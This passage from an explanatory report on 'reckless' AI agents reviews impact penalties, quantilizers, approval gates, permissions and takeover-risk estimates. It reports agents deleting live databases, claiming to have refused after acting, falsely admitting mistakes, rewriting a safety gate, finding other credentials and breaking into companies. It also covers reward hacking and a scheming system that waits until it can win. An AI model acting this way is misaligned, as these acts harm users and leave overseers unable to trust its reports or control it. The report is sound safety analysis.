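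Designers can also combine these methods with a direct safeguard against harm, such as a penalty for changing the world too much, but they need to check that one part doesn't cancel another. For example, utility indifference would cancel a penalty for any disaster that always led people to press the shutdown button. In MONA, by contrast, an overseer can withhold approval from an action that seems dangerous. A neutral agent would respond to a penalty for the damage itself, but not to the threat of being switched off for it.

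People can stop a reckless agent that accepts shutdown, which is an advantage over an agent that resists. Shutdown would probably be enough if the harm were slow and somebody were watching, but it would come too late in a cascade as fast as the Iberian blackout, or after the release of a pathogen.

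## What would prevent or contain the damage?

Shutdown can come too late, so designers also need ways to keep an agent from choosing a destructive plan and to limit the damage if it does. They can change what the agent optimises, train it to ask before it acts, or restrict what its commands can affect.

### Penalising changes to the world

An impact measure is a penalty that makes an agent prefer plans that change the world less. If Marklund and colleagues are right, designers can't list everything people value, so they need a way to protect things not on the list. In the grid controller's formula, an impact measure would put a weight on damage that nobody thought to mention.

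Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total reward at each step:

task reward − β × d

Here d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets how much weight that change gets. An agent with a suitable β still breaks eggs to make an omelette, because there is no other way to make one, but it walks around a vase in its path because the detour takes little extra effort.

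The simplest version of d asks only whether the agent can return the world to the baseline. Breaking one vase already makes that impossible, so breaking a hundred more costs nothing extra. Relative reachability instead compares all the states the agent could still bring about:

d = average over all states x of max(R(baseline, x) − R(now, x), 0)

R(y, x) measures how easily the agent can get from state y to state x, on a scale from 0 (it never can) to 1. A room with three vases, each whole or broken, has eight possible states. Breaking one vase puts four of those states out of reach, so d is 4/8, or 0.5, and breaking all three puts seven out of reach, so d is 7/8, or 0.875.

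The penalty rises with the damage but levels off quickly. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking one gives a d of 0.5, and breaking all of them gives almost exactly 1. An agent willing to break one vase for a given reward would therefore break all hundred for twice that reward. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value most, but somebody would have to specify those states or teach them to the agent.

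Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other, "auxiliary" goals. If Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could achieve auxiliary goal i after taking action a, the agent's score is

task reward − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / ΣQᵢ(nothing)

where "nothing" means taking no action and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The example below uses the paper's default λ of 0.67 and three invented auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the grid controller does nothing.

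| Action | Task reward | Auxiliary goals afterwards | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reroute some power | 0.1 | 9.5, 9.5, 9.5 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Overload the transformers | 0.2 | 2, 4, 9 | 0.34 | −0.14 |

The auxiliary goals need not include what people want. Burnt-out transformers make almost any use of a grid harder, so the loss can be measured with nearly any set of goals. Turner and colleagues chose their auxiliary goals at random and found that five were enough to discourage side effects.

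They tested the method in gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time.

| What the agent should avoid | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling its off switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
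| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if combined with their other design choices. Their own successful agent had a perfect model of the board, and a version that learned without one failed the off-switch test. An impact measure can penalise only the changes an agent predicts. It could correct a grid controller that predicts the transformers will burn out but gives that no weight, but not one that fails to predict the damage.

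### What would have happened otherwise?

Much depends on the baseline against which a penalty measures the agent's impact. If the baseline is the world as the agent first found it, the agent has a reason to stop anything from changing. Krakovna and colleagues put an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. With this baseline and the relative reachability penalty, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change.

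Another baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. This removes the reason to interfere with the customer, but it can lead the agent to undo its own work, a problem called offsetting. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a lasting deviation. Under some versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A grid controller with such a penalty might avert a blackout and later cause one to return to the baseline.

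Both papers recommend comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is then penalized only once for each change, when it makes it, and gains nothing by undoing its good work. To catch delayed harm, the designers simulate what would happen after the action and after doing nothing, assuming the agent takes no further action in either case.

The recommended baseline still fails when doing nothing would be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if a grid would collapse without its controller, the controller may not be penalized for a plan that also ends in collapse.

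Harm that many agents cause together can go unpenalised for the same reason. Suppose 1,000 irrigation agents share a river, which runs dry if more than 100 of them take extra water. One agent's choice makes no difference if 500 others are already taking extra, because the river runs dry anyway, or if only 50 are, because it survives either way. An agent is penalised for the dry river only if exactly 100 others are taking extra, so all 1,000 can help drain the river without any being penalised for its loss.

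The separate penalties would add up correctly if the harm grew in proportion to the water taken. They don't when the harm rises sharply past a threshold, and such thresholds are common in the systems where a catastrophe is most plausible. A company that ran all the agents could calculate one penalty for their combined plan, but rival companies would have to cooperate to do this.

### Impact measures for language models

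Exact relative reachability is impractical outside small simulated worlds because it compares every pair of states. A grid with 30 on-off switches has about a billion states and a billion billion pairs. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that existing impact measures require the agent to observe the state of the world, which an agent working on the open internet cannot do.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language models by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played text adventure games, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options on criteria such as harm and honesty. An option's penalty depended on how far its scores differed from those of the safest available option.

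In one game, the penalty reduced the rate of avoidable ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent without lowering the agent's reward. A stricter setting reduced the rate to 6.2 per cent but also lowered the reward by about a quarter. The violations happened in a story and were identified by other calls to Sonnet 4.5, so the result is only indirect evidence about damage to real systems.

The method adjusts the strength of its penalty, λ, by trial and error. With a target violation rate of 5 per cent, each violation raises λ by 0.095 and each step without one lowers it by 0.005, so 19 such steps cancel one violation. This works for frequent, minor harms. But a grid agent that went a long time without a violation would face a steadily weaker penalty until its first disaster. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

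### Staying close to what trusted people do

A quantilizer limits harm without measuring it. The designer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the plans experienced engineers would propose, weighted by how often they would propose each one. The agent ranks these plans by its own goal and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea while she was a researcher at MIRI, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it.

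The agent chooses only from the top fraction q, so it can pick any given plan at most 1/q times as often as the engineers would:

P(quantilizer picks a plan) ≤ P(engineers pick it) / q

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the engineers'. Suppose one in a million of the engineers' plans causes a $200 billion collapse, an expected loss of $200,000 per plan. In the worst case, all the disastrous plans rank in the top 1 per cent. A quantilizer with q = 1 per cent would then pick one of them one time in 10,000, for an expected loss of $20 million. That is 100 times the engineers' loss, but an agent that maximised its goal might choose a disastrous plan every time. The bound holds even if neither the agent nor its designers can predict which plans are dangerous.

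The bound is much weaker when an agent makes many decisions in a row. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual commands, and engineers give each of them 1 per cent of the time. If their choices are independent, they will give all three once in a million times. A quantilizer that picks each command separately from the top 1 per cent could give all three every time. It could instead choose among whole plans, but it would then need a trusted source of them. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, on the assumption that the harms of separate decisions are independent.

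*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on how the goal is wrong. It works when the goal overlooks harm, but can fail when the goal overlooks something good. For instance, if engineers spend half their time on maintenance that brings no immediate savings, a quantilizer that ranks their actions by immediate savings would leave the maintenance out.

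Carey tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, using recordings of people playing. In each task, an agent trained to maximise a flawed score exploited the flaw. One agent was supposed to make a simulated figure hop forwards, but its score depended on how far the figure leaned, so it made the figure lean over and fall. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation of the players in the hopping task, but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. If imitation is good enough for a dangerous job, a quantilizer may add risk for little benefit.

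Language model researchers have tested a method similar to quantilization called best-of-N sampling, in which the model produces N answers and a scoring program picks the best. An answer can be picked only if it is among the N samples, so this method makes any answer at most N times as likely as it would be in a single sample. With 100 samples, the bound is the same as for a quantilizer with q = 1 per cent, but the model itself has to be the trusted source.

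*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the true quality of the chosen answer eventually fell as the number of samples grew. Spreading the choice over several high-scoring answers avoided this decline. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead describes a method that subtracts points from answers unlike the model's usual ones, because the scoring program is least reliable on those answers.

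*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied softer selection to models that control robots. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8 per cent of their tasks safely. With 75 candidate actions, some settings raised this by 8 or 9 percentage points, which still left almost half of the tasks without a safe completion. Very soft selection lost most of the gain.

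### Teaching agents to ask first

If the agents had asked before every irreversible action, people would have had a chance to prevent most of the database deletions. Current agents do not reliably ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested agents on paired tasks, in which the agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. It found that some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

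*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) gave agents requests that could apply to more than one record. In one version, Qwen3.5-27B often cancelled something without asking which record the user meant. In 63 per cent of those runs, its final message mentioned the other matching record after the cancellation had gone through, so it had the information it needed to ask first. Disclosure was rarer when the action could be undone. In one such test, 11 of the 12 agents that went ahead told the user about the ambiguity in at most half of those runs.

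Training may partly explain why agents guess instead of asking. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites research suggesting that models learn to fill in missing details because their basic training consists of predicting the next word. In the paper's own experiments, none of the trained agents learned to ask which contact a user meant when the request was ambiguous. Other work it cites suggests that agents need explicit examples of asking for clarification.

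A written rule can have a large effect. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that are falsely told their work is wrong and respond by deleting or reversing it. It tests two main remedies on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. One is an instruction to find new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. The other is a gate, a program outside the model that blocks destructive commands until the agent cites such evidence or the user confirms a second time.

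The instruction cut over-correction by about 69 per cent and the gate by about 72 per cent. The two remedies fail differently, which matters more than the gate's small advantage. An agent can ignore the instruction and delete the work, but it can't get past the gate without producing evidence or a confirmation. The gate did less to stop agents from falsely admitting mistakes, because it controlled only their actions.

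More caution also means more interruptions, and *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* found that some agents asked questions even when nothing was unclear. The number of interruptions depends on how well an agent can tell which actions matter. In Anthropic's sample of agents' actions, 0.8 per cent seemed irreversible. An agent that took 1,000 actions a day and asked only about the irreversible ones would interrupt its user 8 times. If it also asked about a tenth of the others, it would interrupt about 107 times. Needless questions could also make users less careful with the important ones. In Anthropic's approval study, testers rejected fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated.

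### Sorting actions by whether people can undo them

An agent or its gate can ask for approval at the right moments only if it can identify which actions are irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that people can always erase an agent's memory of what it has done, but can only partly reverse its effects on the world. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a shared registry of actions sorted by reversibility.

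*POLAR* (2026) scores how reversible each command proposed by an agent is. A command with an exact opposite, such as adding and then removing a calendar entry, gets full marks. If people can only compensate for the effect, the command loses marks for whatever they can't recover, so a booking with a 10 per cent cancellation fee might score 0.9. A time-limited right to cancel counts only while it lasts. A command that uses something up or affects the outside world scores zero.

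Scoring commands one at a time can miss damage that builds up. For example, each small increase in a power line's load is reversible until the line fails. The scores also depend on people describing each tool correctly. Software companies can already label a tool "destructive" under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, but these labels are advisory, and other software may ignore them.

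*Learning to Undo* (2025) reduced catastrophic failures by more than 99 per cent in two small simulated worlds by combining estimates of reversibility with an undo command that returned the agent to an earlier state. Most of the reduction came from the undo command, which a real power company does not have. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) simulated robots that could push objects off a table or spill material. A safety program accurately predicted which situations were beyond recovery, but it mainly helped when the robot could still steer away from them.

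### Limits outside the agent

Permissions determine what an agent can damage. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database could not have done so if its access token had worked only in the test environment. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes Progent, a system that gives each command only the access it needs. Narrow permissions are hard to maintain because people don't always know in advance what a task will require, and granting too much access is easier than being interrupted repeatedly.

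Recoverable deletion protects against mistakes that permissions allow. The system hides deleted data and destroys it only after a delay, such as 30 days. Backups serve the same purpose if the agent cannot reach them. Storing backups under separate credentials would have helped PocketOS more than making additional copies. Neither measure can recover a secret the agent has published or replace a transformer it has burnt out.

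Limits on speed and spending give people time to notice a mistake. The most damage an agent can do is roughly

damage per minute × minutes until somebody stops it

If an agent can delete at most 100 records a minute and staff stop it after half an hour, the company loses at most 3,000 records. But 10,000 agents with the same fault could delete 30 million while each stays within its own limit, so companies also need a limit on the total. These limits must count deleted records rather than requests. A cap on requests per minute would not have helped PocketOS, because its agent did the damage with a single request.

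An automatic check can stop a bad command before it runs. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that looks for invalid commands, such as those with an option that doesn't exist. It caught 95.8 per cent of them but also rejected 10 per cent of valid commands. If one command in 1,000 is invalid, that means about 104 false alarms for each error caught. The program's simplest checks caught half of the errors with no false alarms, so a company could automatically block commands that fail those checks and only issue a warning when a command fails the others. Such checks would usually miss a command to delete the wrong database, because it would be valid.

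Halting an agent after something has gone wrong is riskier, because the system then has to run safely without it. Exchanges can pause trading for a few seconds, as they did in the Flash Crash, but a power grid has to keep supply and demand balanced every second. A grid agent therefore needs a fallback like the one CISA recommends, in which conventional automation takes over on cautious settings. A halt can also be a mistake, as it was when AWS's health checks removed working servers.

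Staged release limits how many copies of an agent a new fault can affect. Suppose a company updates 100 of its 10,000 agents and waits ten days before updating the rest. If a fault affects each updated agent with a probability of 1 in 1,000 a day, it has a 63 per cent chance of appearing during the trial. Releasing the update to every agent at once would cause about ten failures a day. But a ten-day trial in spring would miss a fault that appears only in a heat wave. The flaw behind the CrowdStrike outage went undetected from February to July.

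### Which safeguards need the agent's cooperation?

A reckless agent isn't trying to defeat its overseers, but it may still bypass a safeguard that blocks its goal. Some safeguards depend on the agent's compliance, while others stop it unless it finds a way around them.

| Safeguard | Does it rely on the agent to follow it? | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Impact penalty used in training | Yes, once training has ended | The agent learns to avoid only the side effects it met in training |
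| Written rules and training to ask | Yes | The agent loses track of the rule during a long task |
| "Destructive" labels on tools | Yes, unless a gate enforces them | The agent treats the label as advice |
| Gate on irreversible commands | No | The agent rewrites the gate or uses a tool that the gate does not cover |
| Narrow permissions | No | The agent finds other credentials |
| Spending limit | No | The agent uses resources that have no price |
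| Backups under separate credentials | No | The damage is physical, or private data has already spread |

Astra rewrote a gate in one of OpenAI's simulations, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face found other credentials. Neither case required a plan to escape human control. Engineers should keep a safeguard's code and credentials out of the agent's reach, even if they trust its motives. They can test this by giving the agent a simulated task that it can finish only by breaking the safeguard.

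## How likely is such a catastrophe compared with a takeover, and what priority does it deserve?

Which risk is greater depends on the amount of harm. A reckless agent is more likely than a takeover to cause a disaster costing a few billion dollars, because that requires only a flawed goal and access to something valuable. A takeover is more likely to cause extinction, because killing everyone would require defeating people's efforts to survive. Nobody has good evidence about which risk is greater for catastrophes between these extremes, with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

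### What the published estimates cover

No one seems to have published an estimate of the share of AI catastrophes that would come from reckless agents. The best-known estimates cover either power-seeking alone or all causes combined.

Carlsmith estimates the chance that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divides the argument into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier steps are true.

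| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build advanced AI planners that understand power, at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
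| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He published these figures in 2021 and called the total "highly-unstable". By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent.

The 14 per cent chance of $1 trillion in damage from power-seeking systems is the useful figure for comparing catastrophes, because a failed takeover could still be a catastrophe. Carlsmith gave such damage only a 38 per cent chance of growing into an existential catastrophe, so he expected people to stop these systems more often than not. A 14 per cent chance over 49 years is about 0.3 per cent a year, or one such disaster about every 340 years. Nobody knows whether reckless agents would cause trillion-dollar disasters that often.

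Surveys do not show how likely a reckless accident is. In August 2020, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance estimated the probability of several possible causes, assuming that AI had brought about an existential catastrophe. The options were a hostile superintelligence, many systems that seek influence, the pursuit of easily measured goals, war, misuse and "other scenarios". The median estimate was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each named scenario and 20 per cent for "other scenarios", but for every option at least one researcher gave 70 per cent or more. Reckless accidents would mostly have fallen under "other scenarios", along with many unrelated causes.

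In a larger survey by AI Impacts, a research group, the median machine learning researcher seemed to put the chance of extinction from human-level AI at 5 to 10 per cent. That figure is not specific to any one scenario. MIRI is far more pessimistic and expects extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). This conclusion is about takeover, but an agent could wreck a power grid while humanity kept control of everything else.

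### Could an agent cause extinction by accident?

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They did not assess whether an AI system would try to kill everyone.

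| Method | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not, even with all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads | People are too numerous and too widely spread |
| Engineered pathogens | Possibly, with a combination of pathogens | Isolated communities would survive unless something reached them |
| Heating the planet | Yes, with a few hundred megatons of gases far more potent than carbon dioxide | Somebody would have to make the gases without being stopped |

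Extinction is much harder to cause than catastrophe. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

The researchers concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of doing so
- control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants
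- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it have died

A reckless agent, by definition, does not intend to cause extinction. Vermeer writes, "None of our AI-initiated extinction scenarios could happen by accident." The RAND study, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), describes extinction as implausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". Killing everyone with pathogens would require hunting down the survivors, and doing it with gases would require concealing an enormous industrial effort. An agent that merely neglected the harm would have no reason to do either.

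This is the best available argument against accidental extinction, but it covers only three methods. The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), objects that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI system would limit itself to those three. The conclusion about accidents has the same gap, since an agent might stumble on a danger nobody has thought of.

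The Observatory also argues that an AI system could take control without killing many people. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01 per cent of the country's 9 million inhabitants. Once in control, an AI system could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The Dutch also faced an invading army, and people might fight harder against a machine. But if the argument is right, it makes extinction through takeover more likely and leaves accidental extinction as unlikely as before, because a reckless agent does not try to take control.

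Accidents could still contribute to extinction indirectly. RAND researchers, quoted in The Sociable, warn that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. They also think somebody could unintentionally create an AI system with all four capabilities. A hurried research agent might do so too, if it trained a successor without checking what goals the successor had learned.

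### Why takeover may dominate the worst outcomes

People respond to disasters by evacuating towns, quarantining the sick, bringing in spare equipment and accepting help from abroad. Carlsmith's argument that ordinary damage is passive is strongest when applied to this recovery work, because a burnt-out transformer does nothing to stop engineers from replacing it. A hostile AI system could sabotage the repairs, mislead the people organising them and prepare a further attack. Larger disasters prompt larger efforts to contain them, so only an opponent that can defeat those efforts is likely to do damage on the largest scale.

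An invented example shows how this could reverse the ranking. Suppose ten reckless disasters reach 1,000 deaths for every takeover attempt that does. Suppose also that each time the death toll is about to grow tenfold, people stop half of the reckless disasters but only a tenth of the takeover attempts.

| Deaths | Reckless disasters that get this far | Takeover attempts that get this far |
|---|---|---|
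| 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 0.81 |
| 1 million | 1.3 | 0.73 |
| 10 million | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Everyone (about seven tenfold increases) | 0.08 | 0.48 |

Reckless disasters are more likely than takeovers up to about 8 million deaths, and takeovers are more likely above that. This threshold depends heavily on how well people contain accidents. If reckless disasters became 5.5 times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, as in the power law fitted to computer attacks and failures, the threshold would fall to about 28,000 deaths.

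The argument assumes that the hostile system is good at defeating people. A weak system that seized a few servers might be much easier to contain than a pathogen, which spreads without any strategy. Takeover therefore accounts for most of the worst outcomes only if AI systems become strategically capable and some of them seek power.

### Why reckless disasters may be likelier and come sooner

According to Axios, AI systems would have to become much better at planning autonomously over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown before they could cause humanity to lose control. A reckless agent might need only access to real-world systems to cause a disaster, and people often grant that. If agents become able to cause disasters before they become able to take over, recklessness will be the main danger for a time.

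There is also much more evidence that agents are reckless than that they seek power. They have already deleted live databases and broken into companies, but no known agent has seriously attempted to take control of a society. Anyone who forecasts from observed behaviour will therefore expect more accidents than takeovers.

This position is strong for disasters costing billions of dollars. The North American blackout of 2003 did damage on that scale with no AI agent involved, and a careless agent could plausibly cause a similar one. The position is weaker for catastrophes that kill thousands of people, because agents still rarely control dangerous equipment directly and a mistake would usually have to be followed by several other failures to do that much harm. A lack of takeover attempts so far is also poor evidence about more capable systems, particularly if a scheming system would wait until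 it could win.

During a crisis, people might not be able to tell a takeover from an accident. In a RAND exercise, participants advised the US president after a cyberattack. About a week later in the game, they learned that the attack came from uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading through the world's computer networks and damaging economies and armed forces. Nobody knew the agents' motives. Advisers who mistook a takeover for an accident might respond too slowly, while those who made the opposite mistake might shut down networks that hospitals needed.

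### Could smaller disasters add up?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh rejects the assumption, which she calls the "decisive" view, that an existential catastrophe must come from one overwhelming event. On the alternative "accumulative" view, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares the process to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor add up to a serious problem.

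Her main example is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate almost impossible, surveillance has spread, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust official information, and errors in AI systems spread through health care and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

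Damage accumulates only if it happens faster than society can repair it. Suppose a society can repair 5 units of damage a year and collapses once 100 unrepaired units build up. If AI causes 4 units a year, the damage never builds up. At 6 units a year, the society collapses after 100 years, and at 10 units a year, it collapses after 20. Kasirzadeh's feedback loops would make the collapse happen sooner, because a damaged society would become worse at repairs.

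So far, people have repaired damage much faster than it has built up. PocketOS and most of the computers hit by the CrowdStrike update were working again within five days. Harm to public trust may last longer and is harder to measure, so these cases do not rule out the kind of decline Kasirzadeh describes.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could spread worldwide, but it doesn't show that it would be permanent. RAND estimates that a few thousand people could revive the species, which suggests that extinction, at least, would take more than a worldwide collapse.

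Another objection is that nobody can predict how so many small effects will combine. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as a reason to monitor society for warning signs, and proposes computer simulations to test the hypothesis. Until somebody does that work, the accumulative view describes a possible route to disaster but gives no basis for estimating how likely it is.

Reckless agents also play only a limited part in her example. Much of the harm comes from the deliberate use of AI by criminals, governments and companies, and the blackout is an orchestrated attack. But an agent that overloaded a grid to save money could cause the same final shock. On this view, how much harm a reckless agent does depends as much on the condition of society as on the agent's actions.

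### What priority does each risk deserve?

A simple way to set priorities is to multiply the probability of each disaster by the number of deaths it would cause. A 50 per cent chance of a reckless catastrophe that kills 10,000 people amounts to 5,000 expected deaths. A takeover that killed all 8.2 billion people would match that with a probability of one in 1.6 million. By this measure, anyone who sees even a small chance of such a takeover should worry about it more. The difference grows if we also count the loss of future generations.

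The calculation leaves out how much good the available work would do. Halving the risk of the reckless catastrophe would save 2,500 expected lives. Reducing the probability of the takeover by one in a million would save 8,200, but nobody could tell whether a research project had achieved this. An electricity company, however, can find out in an afternoon whether it can restore its control software from a backup. The cheap work on reckless harm has proven benefits, which is a good reason to do it even if takeover is the greater danger.

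Some people would leave it to companies to prevent recklessness, because visible failures are bad for business. A company whose agent deletes customers' databases will lose those customers. Replit, Railway and OpenAI tightened their safeguards after agents caused harm. A scheming agent, by contrast, might behave well until it was ready to act, leaving companies with nothing visible to fix. If companies will deal with recklessness anyway, charities and governments can do more good by working to prevent takeover.

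This argument is persuasive for frequent mishaps that harm paying customers. It fails when outsiders are harmed, as Hugging Face was. A company that cares only about its own finances may gain by risking other people's lives. Take the grid controller that saves $1 million a day by accepting a 1 in 1,000 daily chance of a $200 billion collapse. If its owner is worth $500 million, the owner can lose no more than that. The owner's expected loss is therefore $500,000 a day, half of what the controller saves, so a controller that served its owner perfectly would overload the lines.

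Governments could change this by requiring the company to insure against the full damage. An insurer that understood the risk would charge at least $200 million a day, so the company would leave the lines alone. But insurers may not know the odds for a new technology, and few could pay out $200 billion.

Learning from failure also requires the first failure to be survivable. Suppose widely used agents have 100 faults, and companies fix each one as soon as it causes harm. If each first failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a catastrophe, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one of the 100 will be. Fixing a fault prevents it from causing harm again, but does nothing about a pathogen that an agent has already released. Public effort on reckless harm should therefore concentrate on rare, severe accidents that mainly hurt outsiders, because companies have the least reason or opportunity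 to learn from these.

### How far does work on one risk help with the other?

Some of the work helps with both risks, so the choice between them is less stark. Vermeer argues that responsible AI development can reduce both the risk of extinction and less serious but more certain harms. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments and developers build strong safety cultures and design systems to be secure from the start. Both measures would also make reckless accidents less likely.

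Other work helps mainly with one risk, or can even make the other worse.

| Work | Effect on reckless harm | Effect on takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Prevents many destructive actions | Slows an agent that is looking for more access |
| Drills in running services without AI | Shortens disruption after an accident | Makes people less dependent on a hostile system |
| Predicting side effects more accurately | Corrects a lack of foresight | Little, since a hostile agent may want the effects |
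| Detecting hidden aims | Little, because a reckless agent may have none | Could expose a plan before the agent acts |
| Making agents indifferent to shutdown | Can remove a reason to be careful | Removes a reason to resist people |

A safeguard against both risks has to meet a higher standard for a hostile agent than for a careless one. A spending limit that stops a careless agent stuck in a loop might not stop an agent that is looking for a way around it. Safeguards designed for a hostile agent will usually stop a careless one too, but they take more resources. Those extra resources would be wasted on a scheduling assistant but are probably justified for an agent that controls a dam or a laboratory, because nobody can be sure in advance which kind of agent it is.

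The two risks also call for different kinds of oversight. Kasirzadeh recommends central, international control of the most advanced AI development, much like the system for limiting nuclear weapons, to prevent a decisive catastrophe. For accumulating damage, she recommends separate bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find. Reckless agents call for more of this second kind of oversight, because an electricity regulator is better placed than an AI laboratory to notice that a grid has too little spare capacity.

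### Do company policies cover reckless agents?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all described reckless behaviour, but usually under other names. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm by the number of casualties or the cost, so a catastrophe caused by a reckless agent would count as severe harm whatever the agent's motive. But the framework tracks dangerous capabilities, and recklessness is not a capability. OpenAI measures recklessness more directly in its tests of Astra.

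Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind count most cases of indifference and gambling as misalignment, but leave mistakes out of most of their analysis. Their paper describes a research approach, not a company commitment. Anthropic described its models' break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. That may be accurate, but it could mean that the problem goes only to the people who configure tests, even though the people who train the models could also have prevented the harm.

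Kasirzadeh warns that separate schemes for social and catastrophic risks leave gaps in which danger can build up unnoticed. Reckless agents could fall into such a gap. For example, a company could give control of a water plant to a model whose skills are too modest to reach any threshold for dangerous capabilities.
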